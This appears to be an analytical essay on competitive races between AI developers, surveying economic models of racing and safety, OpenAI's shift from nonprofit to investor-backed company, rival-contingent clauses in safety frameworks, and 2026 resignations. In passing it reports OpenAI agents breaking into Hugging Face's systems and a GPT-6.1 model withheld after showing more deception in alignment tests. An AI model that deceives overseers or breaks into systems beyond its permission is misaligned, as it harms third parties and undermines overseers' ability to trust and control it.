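Suppose two AI firms compete for a prize worth 100, say the leading position in a new market. Each also has a stake of 100 that a disaster would wipe out, whichever firm caused it. A firm that speeds up raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, lowers its rival's by the same amount, and makes a disaster 1 point more likely. If only one firm speeds up, it gains 10 from the better odds and loses 1 from the added risk, a net gain of 9, while its rival loses 11. If both speed up, their odds of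 winning don't change, but the risk of disaster rises by 2 points and each firm loses 2.

| One firm's gain or loss | Rival keeps its pace | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its pace | 0 | −11 |
| Firm speeds up | +9 | −2 |

A firm is 9 better off if it speeds up, whatever its rival does. So both speed up, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has misjudged the danger, and each would sign a contract that held both to the slower pace.

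A big enough danger stops the race. If speeding up added more than 10 points of risk, a firm would not speed up, whatever its rival did. If it added 9 points, both firms would still speed up, and each would lose 18.

When a firm speeds up, it gains 10 entirely from its rival and ignores the 1 that the rival loses through the added risk. If a court made each firm pay for its rival's expected losses from disaster, a firm that sped up would lose 2 but still gain 10, so the race would go on. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, a single point of risk would be enough to hold both firms back. With these numbers, the contest for the prize matters far more than the ignored damage, but other numbers could reverse that.

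### The first model of an AI race

Later economists started from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates that model in terms of firms. Each firm has a capability, which is how fast it could build a transformative AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

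The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 the firm does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If two firms know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the firms. The risk of disaster is then 1 − Δ/*e*, or zero if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the safety level is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75 per cent. If the leader were any more careful, the other firm would gain by cutting its own precautions almost to nothing and overtaking. If enmity were only 0.4, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.5.

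The danger grows with the number of competitors and the enmity between them. It also grows when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a firm that knows its rival is close behind risks losing the race if it takes precautions. Each firm chooses only once in this model, so no firm can slow down in the hope that a rival will do the same.

### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is mainly about how the number of firms affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" if it does. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, so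 AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. This can be rational. Suppose, for illustration, that the firm that builds AGI gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, that every firm loses 100 if there is one, and that firms have become so careless that the winner causes a catastrophe 60 per cent of the time. Winning is then worth 40 − 60 = −20. Losing to an equally careless rival is worse, at −60, because a catastrophe is just as likely and the rival gets the prize. As Dziuda says in UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the policy school where she works, firms race because other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit them anyway.

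This depends on how much one firm's withdrawal would reduce the risk. If ten equal firms were in the race, each could expect −56 from staying in, so leaving would be better if it cut the chance of doom from 60 per cent to below 56. A firm that resigns itself to racing is therefore assuming that the others would be almost exactly as reckless without it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar trap.

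The 2025 paper derives a "suicide region", a set of conditions under which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. Making the shared catastrophe bigger does not restrain them, contrary to the logic of mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because a war would ruin both sides. In the example above, if the catastrophe cost each firm 1,000 instead of 100, winning would be worth −560 and losing −600. The firm would still be 40 better off winning, because its expected loss from the catastrophe is the same either way.

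A penalty that falls only on the firm responsible, by contrast, can make winning worse than losing. In the original example, a fine of 70 on whoever caused the doom would reduce the value of winning to −62. Nobody could collect that fine after a real doom. However, the paper argues that fear of liability for smaller disasters reduces the risk of both smaller and existential ones, because both come from the same alignment failures and a developer cannot tell in advance which it is risking.

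In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra computing power can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because some of it goes into safety, but makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. Limiting chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors, then giving them enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities. The model could also explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, since a firm in such a race could sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

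### When firms can restrain themselves

Real companies can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without any government. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* that is less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, and only then, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

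A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*. Profits grow at *α* − *β* if the firms race side by side, and at only *g*(*α* − *β*) if they advance together along the safety line, where they run no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to profit growth, which the firms have to weigh against the danger. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would hurt profits as much as racing forever from the safety line.

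| Effective hazard | What can last | With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not endless racing | Above 1 |

The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down loses ground if its rival races regardless. Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Pacing can last if both firms know that any departure would start a permanent race. But if a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, it races too. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that tries slowing down against such a rival earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once. Racing earns the leader less than 2 per cent more, and both firms would do better if they could trust each other to pace.

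Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits in the table fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience and greater danger also help. Danger has a different effect here than in the suicide region because these firms can avoid it completely by staying behind the safety line together, whereas a firm in the suicide region expects someone else to cause the catastrophe.

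Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can develop models internally for a time *L* before its rival sees them, it can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival responds. For intermediate levels of danger, pacing can be sustained only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for independent evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about competitors made things worse, but the firms in their model could not use the information to punish a rival for speeding up.

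This is the most hopeful of the race models, but the firms in it weigh the danger only against their own profits, so they may not slow down for a danger that is much too high for everybody else. Pacing also has to start early. If capabilities are already far above the safety line, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much profit by waiting for safety to catch up. In the model, safety advances by itself, but in reality the firms pay for much of the research.

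### Releasing too early, or waiting for somebody else

Companies also compete over when to release their products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it and decide later. A safe product earns a profit of 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs the firm whatever it is legally liable for. The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins later.

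Suppose the market is worth 1 and each firm's product has a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe. Releasing an unsafe product brings a liability of 1.2, and testing reveals whether a product is safe. Releasing without a test loses 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 on average, so the two firms together would do best to wait. But if the first firm to release keeps 80 per cent of the market instead of half, it earns an extra 0.3 whenever both products turn out to be safe.

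If the firms' technology is so similar that their products are either both safe or both unsafe, both are safe half the time. Going first is then worth 0.15, more than the loss of 0.1, so both firms release early. If the risks are independent, both products are safe only a quarter of the time and going first is worth just 0.075, so neither firm would release early on its own. But if a firm expects its rival to release early, it does better to join in, because the two then share the early market and each loses 0.05, less than the 0.075 it would lose by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. If the first firm kept only 65 per cent of the market, the advantage would be worth less than 0.05 and both would wait.

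Competition can also delay releases when firms use similar technology. If tests are poor and two firms' products are alike, the cheapest way for each firm to find out whether its own product is safe is to see what happens to its rival's. Each may then wait for the other to release first, even when their combined profit would be higher if one of them went ahead. But if a disaster would do great harm to society, Choi and colleagues generally find that everyone is better off if both firms postpone.

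The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and prevent any further harm. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that has escaped its developer's control.

### How much a common rule would slow things down

None of these models gives a length of time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how long the "takeoff period" lasts in a race between three laboratories. This period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Gan takes the main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. These figures are judgements, and Gan presents the results as an illustration.

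Each lab divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent, and total computing power doubles every six months. Some of the danger comes from using capable models and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both kinds, and a year of it at the full-speed rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

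Labs that slow down therefore know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at each dangerous level. If safety research taught them nothing, a slower pace would only prolong the danger, and neither the racing labs nor a common authority would choose it. Gan's results depend on the assumption that safety research makes progress during a slowdown.

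A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the business of all of them. If none happens, each keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning. A lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 per cent chance of the prize, compared with one in three if all three are tied.

*V* is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total danger. Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so their odds of winning stay the same, and the only cost of a month's delay is that the money arrives later. Gan sets that cost, *r*, at 0.25 per cent a month. The labs should keep slowing down until *V* has fallen to *r*.

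A racing lab counts only its own losses, which are one part in *N* of the harm its speed does to the *N* labs. It also gains by getting ahead. It therefore stops slowing down much sooner, when

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value and *κ* measures how strongly the odds of winning depend on arriving early. With three labs, *π* = 0.5 and *κ* = 0.075 a month, the formula gives 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the three labs would if they decided together.

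| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

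The common rule, at 0.06 per cent, almost stops capability research, and the labs finish only because computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. The chance of catastrophe under the rule is 5.8 per cent, or 4.1 per cent if every lab also spends a quarter of its computing power on safety. A rule that delayed arrival by no more than a year would still leave the risk at 47 per cent.

Gan separates the two faults from the example with two firms, the contest for the prize and the harm that labs ignore. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves. But if the labs first start counting all the harm their own research does, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The order matters because a lab that counts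 a third of the harm behaves as though every gain from speed were three times as large. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the reduction. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 per cent, and the ignored harm accounts for more of the reduction than the contest does.

These percentages are less informative than they look, because Gan assumes that labs put half their computing power into capability research and then makes the contest strong enough to explain it. Anything else that makes real labs hurry, such as a belief that the danger is small, is therefore counted as an effect of the contest. When the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, impatience and the ignored harm are enough to make labs race in the model, even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of catastrophe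 between 5 and 10 per cent, though those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the full-speed risk. If the people who run the labs privately believe something similar, the prize may matter less to their speed than Gan's main figures suggest.

### Why openness slows the race and lone restraint barely does

Labs in Gan's model also slow down if they publish everything. In the ideal form of open source, every lab releases its capability findings immediately and all work from one shared frontier. No lab can then get ahead, so moving faster doesn't improve a lab's odds of winning the prize. Each lab's research brings every lab closer to the danger, so each lab weighs the full danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. The labs therefore choose the same pace as under the common rule.

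Real releases fall well short of this because companies publish late, which gives them a head start, and keep some research to themselves. Foreign competitors can read what domestic labs publish. The calculation also treats catastrophe as a loss of control, so it leaves out criminals who might use a freely available AI model.

Restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic because in their model competitors respond to a credible commitment by slowing down as well. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small step back by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the labs' existing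 businesses, and by speeding up if it is smaller. Gan's main scenario is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a small step back by one lab does not change what the others do.

Spending more on safety without limiting speed also disappoints. If every lab raises its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the labs feel safer and raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving no computing power for customers. The risk still falls to 54 per cent, but the race speeds up. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race.

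### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants compete in a simplified race, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. But each unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

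The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the groups facing maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. Many participants played unsafely even when the maximum was 90 per cent. People who were more willing to take risks in a separate test did not choose unsafe development significantly more often.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people, and the strongest was imitation. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafely. Players whose first move was unsafe also tended to keep making unsafe moves. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind did choose unsafe development more often, but this effect was barely significant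 in the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant when the researchers left out the players' opening moves.

The experiment is useful evidence about how people behave once they are in a race, but it can't show that competition makes them reckless, because it had no comparison group playing without a rival. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in most of the models above a disaster hits every firm, whichever one caused it. The imitation fits Fudenberg and Koh's picture, in which restraint survives when each side responds to the other's moves, and it suggests that one side's first careless step could be harmful.

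### Where private ownership comes in

Most of the race models assume rivals, a prize that speed helps to win, and a danger that the rivals share. The equations would stay the same if government laboratories replaced the firms and their directors were equally eager to be first. Private ownership affects these models only through what the players want. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model has development teams but no shareholders. Fudenberg and Koh assume profit-seeking firms, but they suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

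A monopoly can be safer than a competitive industry because it has no rival to race against, and it can be just as capitalist, with the same shareholders and the same pursuit of profit. If one owner bought both firms in the example at the start of this section, speeding up one of them would cost 2 and gain nothing, because the prize would go to the same owner either way. The owner would therefore keep both at the slower pace. Setting *N* = 1 in Gan's formula likewise leaves only *r*, so a single private lab would choose the pace of the common rule.

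A monopoly ends the race between firms, but the remaining firm may still take too much risk if it doesn't pay enough for harm to outsiders. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a monopolist releases a product at the best time for society only if its liability equals the harm to society divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is the benefit to consumers for each unit of the firm's profit. If consumers gain four times as much as the firm, for example, the firm should pay a fifth of the harm. If it pays less, it takes more risk than is best for society.

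The size of the prize also depends partly on the economic system. When Gan cuts the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter and changes nothing else, the risk from three racing labs falls from 75 to 49 per cent. A tax on exceptional profits might therefore slow a race between companies. But it would do little if the competitors want something other than money, and Trout thinks we should assume that the leaders of AI companies see winning as equivalent to deciding the fate of humanity. The leaders of a public laboratory could want that power just as much.

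People who blame capitalism can reasonably reply that these models don't explain where the competitors come from. Gan fixes the number of labs in advance, and Fudenberg and Koh, like Choi and colleagues, assume two firms. In a capitalist economy, a company that earned monopoly profits from AI would attract investors to finance a challenger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that every extra competitor shifts resources from safety to speed, so capitalism could increase the danger by creating more competitors.

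The best support for the tool view is that, in Gan's model, a common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 6 per cent while all three labs stay in private hands. But Gan assumes that the rule binds every lab, and the model leaves out politics. Each lab would gain if it alone broke the rule, so it would also gain if it could persuade a government to exempt it.

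## What profit and competition have done to safety in practice

OpenAI started without shareholders and took them on in stages, so it is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how the need for money affects an AI laboratory.

### How a nonprofit came to need investors

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 so that it would not have to earn a financial return. OpenAI (2024) reports on its website that donors gave it $137 million in cash and cloud companies added at least $100 million in free or discounted computing. The researchers had expected progress to depend on the ideas of a few excellent people, but it depended largely on computing power. By 2019 they estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than seventy times what donors had given in cash.

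In March 2019 OpenAI therefore created what it called a capped-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit's board. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) announced that investors and staff had signed papers accepting that the mission came before their money. It also promised to merge with another organisation that shared its values if that would avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise, even if investors then got nothing. It planned to build technology and no commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI.

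OpenAI's plan to do without products lasted about a year. By 2020 it had to show that it could earn money before it could raise more, so it built its first product. ChatGPT followed in 2022, and by the end of 2024 the company wanted more capital than it had imagined needing. It said that investors at that scale needed "conventional equity". Its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual governance. Investors in its two latest funding rounds could reportedly demand tens of billions of dollars back if it did not end the nonprofit's control by certain dates.

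OpenAI first proposed giving the nonprofit shares and charitable work but no control over the company. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California pushed back, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, but it still dropped the cap on profits. Sam Altman wrote in a letter to employees that the cap made sense when there might be one dominant effort to build AGI, but not in a world with many (OpenAI, 2025).

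| | Legal form | Most an investor could earn | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nonprofit | Nothing | The nonprofit's board |
| 2019 | Capped-profit company | 100 times the stake, in the first round | The nonprofit's board |
| 2025 | Public benefit corporation, which must weigh its mission as well as its shareholders | No limit | The nonprofit's board, through its power to appoint directors |

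The cap made the prize smaller, and in Gan's model a smaller prize slows the race. But in the model the prize shrinks for every lab at once. A single company with capped returns would face the same rivals and have more trouble raising money, which is roughly what happened. Investors insisted on ordinary shares partly because they could buy them elsewhere, so it is hard to say whether ownership or competition caused the damage.

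The *Writeup of OpenAI Forum event with Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam* reports that Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought easier access to capital could determine whether OpenAI drove the technological change or was "just one of the companies doing so". Page Hedley remembered the same wish to be first from the nonprofit years. Pachocki likewise recalls that OpenAI sought much more computing power from about 2017 because its researchers believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI.

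### What control is worth

After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake worth about $130 billion, according to the board's chair (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). That was 26 per cent of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the other 47 per cent (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

Delaware's attorney general obtained several conditions before she agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. These terms are stronger than those of ordinary company law, and officials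 of a capitalist state negotiated them with a private company.

How well the terms work depends on the people who apply them. When the restructuring closed, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist and the safety committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. Another director was due to leave the company's board within a year. So most of the people who can stop a release are also responsible for the business seeking it.

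The nonprofit's board has tried to use its ultimate power once. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dispute was not clearly about safety, but it showed that investors with no vote on the board could still have great influence, because the laboratory needed their computers and its staff could leave for a richer employer.

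Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, and a separate trust elects some of its directors. It needs money just as badly. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's securities filing that month disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would need about thirteen years of revenue to cover them. The company is betting that its revenue will keep growing fast, and the surest way to make it grow is to sell better models. Anthropic could still slow down, but the commitments make that much more expensive.

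### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The leading laboratories publish frameworks that set out which safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

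There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. Suppose one firm's safeguards block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, while a rival's equally capable model blocks 50. Anyone planning an attack will use the rival's model. If the first firm then weakens its safeguards to block only 60, attackers gain little, and the firm's honest customers get fewer refusals.

But 60 is still more protective than 50, so the last condition would allow it. A third firm could then make the same calculation. The least careful developer sets the standard for everyone, though no one has broken a rule. The argument also fails if the rival's model is weaker, harder to get or about to be withdrawn, and the firm judging this is the one that would benefit from looser rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the clause appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI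 had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it not to train or release more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. In 2024 it added that it might lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level without equivalent protection. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral promise to stop. The new policy commits Anthropic to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish more about its risks. Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors were moving ahead quickly.

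This is the best evidence in the record that competition weakens safety rules. Both companies wrote the effect of competition into their own policies, so there is no need to guess their motives. The evidence would be stronger if someone could show that a weaker clause had led to a more dangerous release. A company might also have made an unrealistic promise in 2023 and used its rivals as an excuse to drop it three years later.

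### The autumn of 2026

Couldry's case relies on the reason Pachocki (2026) gives in *An Alien Mind* for steering OpenAI's research towards self-improving AI, that it is "the only way to remain at the frontier". In the next paragraph, though, Pachocki stresses that he does not mean that greatly accelerating the research is the right collective choice for researchers. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

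Together, the two paragraphs describe a firm in the prisoner's dilemma. The essay also gives an example of how this affects research. OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but has chosen not to prioritize that, because it considers self-improvement and automating alignment research more urgent. In *An Alien Mind*, a newsletter commentary with the same title as the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) blames competitive pressure for that choice and would prefer the reverse. He concedes that self-improvement and automated safety research look very similar technically, which makes it hard to tell how much competition influenced the choice.

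Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had trained models at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent.

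Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes how some AI enthusiasts suspected a coordinated campaign for rules that would favour the largest companies. Coxon is an unlikely agent for such a plan, because he left the company two months before his shares were due to vest. In Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*, he insists that the staff who ask for regulation mean it, because they feel "trapped in a race" and fear how it will end. He is a good witness to what his colleagues believe. Hugging Face's chief executive compared asking him about extinction to asking an air-conditioning engineer about climate change. The comparison is rude, but it is fair in that being sincere doesn't make someone an expert.

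David Robinson left OpenAI later that month. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 major releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's approach of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He thought the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. His main example was from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

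Robinson wants AI developers to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slower planning. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he saw the problem as one of culture as well as rules, but expected that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. The nuclear plants he admires are often private businesses, so his complaint fits the view that capitalism can be misapplied better than the view that it causes AI safety problems. OpenAI replied that it was working to keep its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

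### Restraint, and what it cost

AI companies have sometimes held back models over safety concerns. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reportedly said this was because the model had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception. OpenAI had already limited access to the earlier GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking abilities, and Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public for similar reasons, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI* reports.

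Couldry doubted that such restraint would survive the run-up to a stock-market flotation, but OpenAI held the model back when it was already preparing to go public. Six days before the cancellation, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations and were under pressure to keep improving their models to justify them.

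How much credit OpenAI deserves depends on how much the delay cost it. It released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the very next day, so it still had something new to sell. The Hugging Face break-in had made the public unusually alert, and a deceptive model that caused another scandal might have cost the company more on the stock market than the delay did. If so, the market rewarded caution, which still counts against the view that capitalism causes AI safety problems. A harder test would be a model whose dangers customers would not notice until much later.

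Companies have also asked for limits on themselves. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, asking for government help because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. After Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Asking for binding rules requires little of a company until someone writes them, and could even be profitable if the rules kept out smaller firms. But the employees who signed would lose too if their companies' growth slowed.

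Customers pay for one kind of safety. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, whether a model tries to do its assigned task, from value alignment, whether it behaves decently in unfamiliar situations or when nobody is watching. He calls work on the first "extremely practically relevant", and a company that buys an AI assistant does want one that follows instructions. Training models on human feedback began as alignment research and became the key to the first commercial assistants. Nobody buys value alignment in the same way, because its benefits appear mostly in situations that customers hope will never happen.

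The expert panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated "competitive dynamics" 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with AI systems that have dangerous capabilities and above the other 22 risks. The panel estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments took pragmatic measures, the estimate for competition was no longer above 10 per cent, but the estimate for dangerous capabilities still was.

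The panel therefore expected ordinary measures to help more with the race than with the technology, which supports the tool view. But the survey's definition of competition includes "state-like actors" as well as developers, so its results don't separate capitalism from rivalry between governments. The percentages are also averages of what 272 people believe, not figures drawn from a record of past catastrophes.

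The record of AI companies cannot show how much of the danger comes from competition, because nobody has seen a frontier laboratory without it. OpenAI's nonprofit years are the nearest thing, but Google was already ahead of it then. Apertus had no shareholders, but the Swiss institutions behind it were not trying to build the most capable model in the world. Comparing careful companies with careless ones doesn't help either, since all of them face the same rivals. Older industries allow better comparisons because some firms faced more competition than others, or started facing it on a known date.

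### Garages, bond ratings and reactors

*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* is a short online answer to people who hope that careless AI companies will simply lose. It argues that cutting corners can pay, since Volkswagen and Boeing both did so and remained giants. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in two crashes after managers played down a flaw they knew about. Cutting corners can pay, but both examples are famous companies that got caught, and Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries in the year of the second crash. Three economic studies examine more systematically whether cutting corners pays.

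In New York State, private garages carry out the vehicle emissions tests that the law requires. The state limits the price, so garages cannot win customers by charging less, but they can attract drivers with dirty cars by being lenient, which is illegal. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, 2013) uses records of 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages to compare garages with many nearby competitors to those with few.

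Garages with more local competitors passed cars on emissions tests at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The extra pollution was an externality that harmed everyone who breathes the air, and competition made it worse by letting customers choose their inspector. Competition was not randomly assigned, so neighbourhoods with many garages might differ in other ways, but the lost customers are direct evidence that garages faced pressure to pass cars.

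Similarly, a company that issues a bond pays a credit rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had most of this business until Fitch grew into a serious third agency through mergers around 2000. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) compared industries in which Fitch gained a lot of market share with industries in which it gained little.

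As Fitch's market share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting which companies would default. For years, critics had asked for more competition in the hope that it would improve ratings. But Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined the result in 2015 and found no relation between Fitch's share and the ratings once they allowed for lasting differences between industries.

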